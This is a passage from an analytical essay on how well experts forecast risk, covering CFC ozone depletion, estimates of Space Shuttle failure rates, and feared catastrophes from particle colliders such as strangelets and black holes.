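A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which takes its oxygen and releases the chlorine. The chlorine can repeat this cycle, destroying more ozone, for up to two years, according to *Ozone depletion*, an encyclopedia article. The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and resumes if a hydroxyl molecule frees the chlorine. Eventually the hydrogen chloride sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it.

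The world made about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1972. Molina and Rowland calculated that if production continued at this rate, the amount in the air would level off at 10 to 30 times its current level. By then the CFCs would be releasing about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth. They gave no percentage for the ozone loss, but compared the chlorine with nitric oxide from a fleet of supersonic aircraft. Other scientists had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules would destroy 6% of the ozone, and the slow step of the chlorine cycle ran six times faster than the matching step for nitrogen. Over the next year, several groups calculated that the eventual loss would be around 10%.

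They also warned that any ozone loss people observed would keep growing for some time even if CFC production stopped, because a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years and those already near the ground had yet to rise. They admitted that they had considered only reactions between gases, and wrote that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

### What the manufacturers said

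DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon and made about a quarter of the world's supply. By 1968, customers were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

Raymond McCarthy, who directed research in DuPont's Freon division, told Congress in December 1974 that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". He also promised that DuPont would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, and the company repeated the promise in full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975.

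The manufacturers had several reasons to doubt the theory. Nobody had observed any ozone loss. Volcanoes and the sea also put chlorine into the air, and some unknown process might be removing CFCs before they reached the stratosphere. The models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British specialist in the movement of air, who ridiculed the theory and thought the atmosphere far too robust for CFCs to damage.

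Some of these doubts could be tested, and the manufacturers paid for part of the research. In 1975 scientists sent instruments up on balloons and found that CFC concentrations fell with height much as the theory predicted. Others soon detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, along with hydrogen fluoride in amounts that pointed to CFCs, since volcanoes supply little of it at that height. By about 1977 it was no longer true that the theory lacked concrete evidence, though nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

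The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to limit the remaining uses, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The proposal stalled under President Reagan, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

In September 1986 the Alliance accepted that an international agreement should limit the growth of production, and DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions. DuPont did not accept that CFCs had already done damage. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who had reminded the company of its promise that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of more than 100 scientists, organised by NASA, reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont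 announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Four estimates from the Academy

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory four times between 1976 and 1984. Each time it estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if people kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate.

| Report | Eventual loss | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% | Chlorine nitrate ties up some of the chlorine |
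| 1979 | 16.5%, with a 95% range of 5% to 28% | A faster reaction produces more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% | New measurements imply less hydroxyl, so more chlorine stays locked up |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Further corrections to reaction rates |

The theory hardly changed over those eight years. The estimates changed because ozone loss depends on the small share of stratospheric chlorine that is free, and a modest error in the rate of one reaction can greatly change the calculated share. The rest of the chlorine is held in harmless "reservoir" compounds, mainly hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

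Rowland and Molina themselves pointed out in 1976 that chlorine nitrate would last longer than chemists had assumed, which roughly halved the estimate of ozone loss and delayed the Academy's first report. In 1977 two American chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with hydroperoxyl many times faster than previously accepted. The reaction produces hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the estimate more than doubled. Later measurements showed that hydroxyl disappears faster than expected, and the estimate fell again.

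The Academy's reviewers were too confident in 1979. They gave a 1 in 40 chance that the ozone loss would be below 5%, but within five years the best models all predicted a loss smaller than that. The Lewis group had made the same criticism of WASH-1400 in 1978, saying its error bounds were too narrow.

### The hole over Antarctica

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA, 2026). The amount overhead varies with season and latitude, from about 250 to 450 units at the stations charted by Rowland (2006), which makes a global loss of 1% or 2% hard to detect.

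The loss over Antarctica was far larger. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had ozone records from the Halley Bay station going back to 1957. October ozone there averaged about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s and had fallen to about 200 by 1984. Farman was cautious and waited for readings from a replacement instrument before publishing. The three reported the loss in *Nature* in May 1985 and blamed CFCs, although their chemical explanation was wrong.

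A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. Its software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, because nobody had ever seen ozone so low, but it did not throw those values away, as a popular story claims.

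NASA's scientists noticed the large cluster of flagged readings in 1984. They compared it with measurements from the ground station at the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal ozone levels. The NASA team was still preparing to present its results when Farman's paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the loss covered an area about the size of Antarctica.

Every model of the time predicted that ozone losses up to 1985 would be tiny. An instrument fault was therefore the natural explanation for a low reading, which helps explain why the two groups with the best data took years to trust it.

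### Reactions on ice clouds

The 1974 cycle could not have caused the hole, because its slow step needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the polar lower stratosphere in spring. Most of the chlorine there should also have been bound in reservoir compounds.

In 1986 Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, and three colleagues, one of them Rowland, proposed that ice clouds released it. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. The air becomes cold enough, below about −78°C, for thin clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the surface of their particles, the two reservoir compounds react with each other:

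HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

As gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react with each other. On ice particles they react quickly, producing chlorine gas and nitric acid. The chlorine gas escapes, while the nitric acid stays in the particles and holds the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which destroy ozone.

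Luisa and Mario Molina found in the laboratory how ozone destruction could continue without free oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight breaks the pair apart into oxygen and two free chlorine atoms. Because two molecules must meet, the rate of this step rises with the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration. This partly explains why the hole appeared so suddenly while CFC levels were rising steadily.

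Some scientists still thought that changing winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole. In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew from Chile into the polar vortex. Its instruments measured low levels of ozone where chlorine monoxide was high, and even small rises in chlorine monoxide matched drops in ozone. This made the other explanations much less likely.

### How each group did

The atmospheric chemists were right that CFCs would reach the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. Satellite records later showed ozone loss at around 40 kilometres, as expected from the chlorine cycle proposed in 1974. But the chemists expected a gradual global decline over about a century, and by 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Even in northern mid-latitudes, the NASA panel found a loss of roughly 2%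 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, about what the Academy had forecast in 1984 as the eventual worldwide total.

The chemists made the same type of argument failure as the designers of Castle Bravo, who left out a reaction. They had less excuse than the designers for being surprised, because Molina and Rowland had identified the gap in their first paper. For the next ten years modellers refined the reactions they could measure in a gas, and they became less worried as their estimates of ozone loss fell. Anyone following the Academy's estimates would have been least alarmed in 1984, when the ozone hole already existed.

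The manufacturers did worse. They gave no probabilities, but they consistently treated the hazard as less likely than it was. They were right that the models were crude, but they wrongly inferred that the danger was overstated, when a crude model can also underestimate it. Their extensive knowledge of making and using CFCs was of little help in predicting what happened to the molecules 25 kilometres up.

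Commercial interest probably explains much of the rest. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, but McCarthy spoke for the division that sold them. S. C. Johnson, which used CFCs in only a small share of its spray cans, stopped using them in 1975, while the producers were still disputing the theory. DuPont's change of mind also fits its interests, because substitutes would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without regulation, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop them. Still, the timing in March 1988 suggests that evidence mattered as well, because a company acting only on its interests would have had little reason to deny the need for cuts three weeks before announcing a complete halt.

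Scientists from other fields have a mixed record on CFCs. Lovelock invented the detector that found them in the air, but he was wrong to think they could do no harm there. Scorer relied on a general impression that the atmosphere was robust and offered no calculation to rival Molina and Rowland's. But Rowland and Molina were also newcomers in 1973, from another branch of chemistry. Unlike Scorer, they traced the molecules step by step and published numbers that specialists could check and correct.

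Without a count of the environmental alarms that proved false, the CFC case can't show how often such warnings deserve belief.

### Was it reasonable to wait for more evidence?

The manufacturers can argue that hindsight makes them look worse than they were. In 1975 the theory was a year old, no one had seen any damage, and CFCs had replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In 1976 an Academy committee chaired by the statistician John Tukey partly agreed with them. It expected that regulation would be needed but advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements.

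The figures available at the time support that advice. The CFCs in the air in the early 1970s amounted to about five years' production, so two more years at the same rate would add about 40%. If a stock 10 to 30 times as large would destroy 7% of the ozone, and if the loss grew in proportion to the stock, the delay would increase the loss by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, the case for a long delay is much weaker. Thirteen years at the 1972 rate would add 2.6 times the original stock and reduce ozone by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The damage would be slow to undo. If a CFC molecule lasts 100 years on average, 82% of the stock remains twenty years after production stops. The manufacturers insisted on a measured loss before acting, so they were asking the public to accept that loss and several decades of further damage. In Antarctica, the loss did not grow in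 proportion to the chlorine, so waiting did more harm than anyone could then have calculated.

The case for waiting also varied with the product. Refrigerators had no good alternative to CFCs in the 1970s, but spray cans did, including cheap hydrocarbons and simple hand pumps. Demanding more evidence in 1975 was therefore reasonable for refrigerators but hard to defend for spray cans. It became harder to defend for any use once the manufacturers had cut back their work on substitutes.

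### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research aircraft was still flying over Antarctica. The negotiators had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because scientists had not yet agreed on its cause. Instead, the negotiators acted on the models' forecasts of what would happen if CFC production kept growing. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

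Every country has since ratified the treaty. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. This makes the early forecasts harder to score, because they assumed production would continue. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would happen if production grew by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

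The 2022 international assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

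The ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA ranked the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex had enlarged the 2026 hole. Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

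The treaty exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters expected only about 0.5% to escape and production to decline. But production has more than doubled since 2000, and about 3.6% escapes, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in mid-latitudes by about seven years.

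## The Space Shuttle's estimated and actual failure rates

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two of those flights killed their crews of seven. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Before Challenger, several groups estimated the probability of failure, which hardly anyone had done for recombinant DNA. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttle then flew often enough to show that some of these estimates were badly wrong.

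### Estimates from earlier rockets

NASA needed risk estimates because it planned to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe carrying plutonium, on the Shuttle, and an accident might scatter the plutonium. The analysts worried most about the two solid rocket boosters, which burned for the first two minutes of flight.

According to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study's analysts found that solid rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as a matter of "engineering judgment".

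A 1983 report by Teledyne Energy Systems for the US Air Force used the failure rates of boosters in Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programmes to estimate that a booster would fail once in every 35 Shuttle launches, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*. Jones gives the Air Force's figure as about 1 in 100. If that figure is for a single booster, the two estimates are closer than they look, since each Shuttle carried two boosters.

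Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting people from rockets that went off course, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman noted that this count included the first flights of new designs. He suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket and perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care, but thought 1 in 1,000 could not be achieved. The chance of a failure roughly doubles with a pair of boosters.

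A federal panel that advised the White House on launches with radioactive cargo was more optimistic. It put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on 1,903 earlier launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. The panel was still arguing with NASA, which wanted a much lower figure, when Challenger exploded. Analysts had thus drawn estimates nearly thirty times apart from similar records. To use such a record, they must judge which past failures no longer apply to a new booster, and they can reasonably disagree.

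NASA had some reason to expect its boosters to be more reliable than average. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* notes that the designers based them mainly on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. But the designers changed the joints between the boosters' segments. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explains that the new joint was longer and more flexible than the Titan's and had to withstand a pressure one-third higher. It also had a second rubber O-ring as a backup seal and a port where technicians could blow in air to check for leaks.

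Hot gas escaped through one of these joints and destroyed Challenger. Feynman (1987) adds that the leak test had been making holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings. The Titan's record was good evidence about the parts the designers had copied but much weaker evidence about those they had changed.

### NASA's 1 in 100,000

Before the Challenger accident, NASA told its risk analysts to supplement the scarce flight data with its own experts' opinions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, report that these experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. Analysts who used such opinions estimated the chance of losing the whole Shuttle at one in several thousand, while NASA managers quoted the experts' booster figure of 1 in 100,000 for the whole Shuttle.

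In March 1986 NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 was a "design objective" and that the boosters met it. Feynman found a similar confusion between a target and an estimate in a 1985 NASA safety analysis, which described the chance of success on a crewed flight as "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

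The managers had a reason to distrust statistics. During the Apollo programme of the 1960s, NASA analysts had put the chance of a successful Moon mission at less than 5%. Silveira said the results were so pessimistic that NASA threw the study away. Six of the seven crews later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts had used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for the subsystems, which made their estimate of the overall risk far too high. NASA could have fixed this by using better failure rates, but it largely gave up the calculations.

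### Feynman and the engineers

Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning theoretical physicist, had never worked on the Shuttle when he joined the commission investigating Challenger. Its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers, wanted to proceed through orderly meetings, while Feynman wanted to question the technical staff directly. The day before the first meeting, Feynman arranged a briefing from engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He wrote in the second line of his notes that hot gas had scorched the O-rings on earlier flights.

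Insiders also gave Feynman his most famous clue. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, asked him what cold does to rubber. Challenger had taken off at 29°F (−2°C), and the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F (12°C). Feynman knew that cold rubber stiffens and is slower to spring back and close a gap. He credited Kutyna and wrote that a professor of physics always has to be told what to look for.

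For his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and engineers at Marshall, who reported to the managers, said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman checked these figures against the engines' operating record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of operation, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, that meant one surprise in 500 engine flights, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed.

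No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but that does little to show which of these estimates was accurate. Even if the engines had carried a 1 in 300 risk of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, the chance of completing 135 flights without such a loss would have been 64%.

Feynman also examined how officials had reasoned about the O-rings. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the centre, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Engineers would call that a failed design, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Officials also relied on a formula to predict the erosion, although some of the measurements behind it were twice what it predicted.

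Feynman thought much better of the flight software. A separate group tested each new program as a hostile customer would, and the programmers treated any error the group found as serious. Insiders could keep high standards when some of them were assigned to find the others' mistakes.

Feynman reported that the working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100. This is limited evidence of foresight, because he spoke to them after Challenger, when they had good reason to be more pessimistic, and his appendix doesn't report how many he asked. The Air Force's estimate of 1 in 35 is better evidence, because Teledyne's analysts recorded it three years before the accident.

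### How the estimates scored

If every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and the flights are independent, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴.

The table applies this to four of the estimates and also gives the chance of at least one loss by the 25th flight, Challenger's last. The Air Force and panel figures cover only the boosters, so the corresponding estimates for the whole Shuttle would have been somewhat higher.

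| Estimate per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | Two or more losses in 135 | Exactly two losses in 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA management) | 0.025% | 0.00009% | 0.00009% |
| 1 in 1,000 (federal panel) | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 22% | 39% | 24% |
| 1 in 35 (Air Force report) | 52% | 90% | 16% |

If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. The actual result, exactly two losses, was about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under management's. Someone who initially favored management's figure by a thousand to one should therefore have ended up favoring the engineers' figure by about 260 to one. The milder estimate of one in several thousand also fits the record poorly, since at 1 in 5,000 the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in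 2,800.

Two losses in 135 flights are too few to show whether the engineers or the Air Force estimated the risk more accurately, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 555 to 1 in 19. At the Air Force's estimate of 1 in 35, the chance of a booster failure by the 25th flight was about even. Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, overstated the risk when he wrote afterwards that this estimate strongly suggested a catastrophe had been a virtual certainty.

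### Why the early flights look worse in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA estimated how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin found that the risk fell almost tenfold over the programme, which puts the last flights near 1 in 90.

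The estimates for the early flights rose because the accidents revealed two dangers that analysts had missed or underrated. One was hot gas escaping through the booster joints, and the other was foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Both had been present since the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened. They found that the full risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time.

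If the full risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That is twice the engineers' figure and 2,000 times management's, so NASA could have learned that its official figure was far too low without foreseeing either accident. But the recalculation probably overstates how well analysts could have done in 1986, because it relies on a model that later analysts built with far more data.

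The retrospective figures are also estimates. They imply about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. If the figures are right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%. The early crews may have been somewhat lucky, or the model may somewhat overstate the risk.

Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps, with little improvement during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that changes after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to strike the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

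New rockets generally fail more often than their designers calculate. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have exposed many of its early faults. To estimate the risk of a new vehicle's first flights, Cross and Vesely therefore start from the record of earlier launches. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11.

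Ullian's raw count, doubled for two boosters, gives about 1 in 12. From that count, someone who knew only that the Shuttle was a new rocket with two boosters could have come closer to NASA's eventual figure than any of the four estimates in the table. The match is partly luck, because Ullian counted only booster failures and NASA's figure covers every way of losing the crew. But unlike the detailed calculations, the count automatically included faults that nobody had yet thought of.

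### How leaking seals became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying with seals it knew were leaking. According to Jones, she expected to find managers breaking safety rules under pressure, as the Rogers Commission had concluded. She found that they had followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable.

Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". The design did not allow for seal erosion, but a seal eroded and the Shuttle still returned safely. Reviewers studied the damage and formally accepted it as a tolerable risk. The next time a seal eroded, they could cite that decision, and the damage began to look normal. Vaughan argued that tight schedules encouraged this, and that NASA's structure kept its leaders from seeing how serious the problem was.

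Feynman noticed that one recommendation in a NASA briefing called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical", while another on the same page said it was safe to keep flying. The earlier safe flights were poor evidence of safety, because a joint with a 1 in 50 chance of failing on each flight would survive 24 flights 62% of the time. The damage found after some of those flights was better evidence, and it suggested that flying was unsafe. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk, much as precursor events do for nuclear reactors.

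Jones objects that Vaughan's account stops too early, because if managers followed the rules and a crew still died, the rules may have been bad. He also blames the design, which put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, behind fragile heat-shield tiles and without an escape system. NASA had stopped doing the risk analysis that might have warned the designers. A better safety culture would have prevented some accidents, but in his view it could not have made the Shuttle safe.

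Feynman suspected that managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding, though he allowed that they might have believed their figure. Vaughan's evidence suggests that at least those who approved the launch were sincere. Her account convincingly explains why reviewers accepted each leak, and it fits well with Hamlin's finding that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights. It explains the figure of 1 in 100,000 less well, because NASA had rejected the record of earlier rockets in its first risk study.

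### Managers and engineers

The largest disagreement in this case was among NASA's insiders, between managers and engineers. The engineers saw the Shuttle's faults directly, while the managers had to defend its budget and schedule. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold. Jones explains that they lost the argument partly because the launch process required data to stop a flight, and they had a well-founded worry but no proof. Requiring those who wanted to launch to prove it was safe would have favoured the engineers, whose estimate was better.

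However, engineers were not always right. Rocketdyne's engineers, whose company made the main engines, were about 30 times more optimistic about them than Marshall's engineers were.

Knowledge could also get lost between groups of engineers. In the early 1990s NASA commissioned a study of the tiles on the Shuttle's underside, which found that they accounted for about 10% of the risk of losing a Shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the study traced part of this danger to insulation falling from the fuel tank. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2003 foam insulation from the tank broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered through it during the return to Earth. In a report carried by SpaceRef, observers of NASA's recovery from the accident wrote that much of the workforce at the "working levels" understood the problems, and that some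 always had.

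## Particle colliders and the estimates of global catastrophe

A particle collider accelerates atomic nuclei, or particles from inside them, to almost the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the debris. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to collide gold nuclei, when a British newspaper reported that the collider might destroy the Earth. The fear returned in 2008, as the European laboratory CERN finished the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

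Unlike the Space Shuttle, a collider could not build up a record of disasters, because the first one could destroy the Earth. Physicists therefore had to rely on theory and astronomical observations for evidence. Nearly all who studied the question concluded that both colliders were safe. The dispute was mainly about whether the published arguments justified the confidence expressed in them.

### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

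Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei, though nobody has ever found any. Physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet.

A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons and behave like a heavy atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that once the strangelet weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

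Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might start a bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed 20 experts, whose average estimate of the chance that our vacuum could decay this way was 45%, with answers ranging from about zero to 95%. More than half thought that no technology could trigger the decay even if decay were possible.

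The third fear was a microscopic black hole. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a proton collision in the LHC releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding, and ordinary gravity is far too weak to make a black hole from that. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If they are right, the LHC might produce black holes. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet detected. A black hole that failed to evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

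### Wagner's letter and the Brookhaven review

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who had no role in the project, about the danger of black holes from RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that RHIC could not credibly make one. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek then mentioned strangelets, apparently as an afterthought, as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Wilczek added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but journalists took up the story. An insider had raised the more serious worry, as had happened with atmospheric ignition in 1942.

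Brookhaven's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the dangers. They finished by the end of September (Johnson, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016).

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do harm, the stable form were negatively charged, and RHIC could make it. They thought each condition was unlikely to hold, especially the last, because a strangelet is cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot.

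They also estimated how rarely a collision would produce one. Experiments at lower energies had shown that each extra proton or neutron in a clump cuts the number produced to about a fiftieth, and physicists had estimated that each strange quark cuts it to about a fifth. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need about 22 strange quarks. Starting from a nucleus of heavy hydrogen, which has two particles and appears in nearly every collision, the chance per collision is

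0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

RHIC's planners expected about 200 billion collisions in ten years, which gives a total chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of producing a strangelet. The calculation is designed to overstate the danger in one respect, since it assumes that a clump of the right particles always turns into a strangelet. But it also extrapolates a pattern seen in small clumps far beyond what experimenters had measured.

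### The cosmic-ray argument

The reviewers also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays are protons and other nuclei that fly through space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If collisions at collider energies could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should already have destroyed many.

Ellis and colleagues compared the LHC's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over their lifetimes. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun.

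Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same argument against vacuum decay in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues updated the 1983 figures and estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or higher, had occurred in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for collisions between gold nuclei rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

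The argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because a collider could make slow ones, which cosmic rays usually would not. When two identical cars crash head-on at equal speeds, the wreckage stays roughly where it is, but when a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides on. RHIC's two beams had equal and opposite speeds, so a strangelet made in the middle of the collision could be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits something stationary, so a strangelet made the same way would fly off at nearly the speed of light, and the first nucleus it struck would probably break it apart. The Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if slow strangelets were deadly.

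Dar and colleagues identified this gap and looked for natural collisions that resemble a collider's. Cosmic rays occasionally collide almost head-on in space with nearly equal energies. A strangelet made that way would be slow and would come to rest in the gas between the stars. Some of this gas later forms new stars, and a strangelet inside a star would consume the star, probably in an explosion like a supernova.

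If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, Dar and colleagues calculated that an average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p of them. They assumed a galaxy of 25 billion stars and 10 billion years for strangelets to build up, so the galaxy would lose stars at a rate of

(2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p per year.

A galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues thought astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, or 0.0025 per year, so p, the risk per collision, must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 20 billion collisions a year. The risk was therefore less than 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

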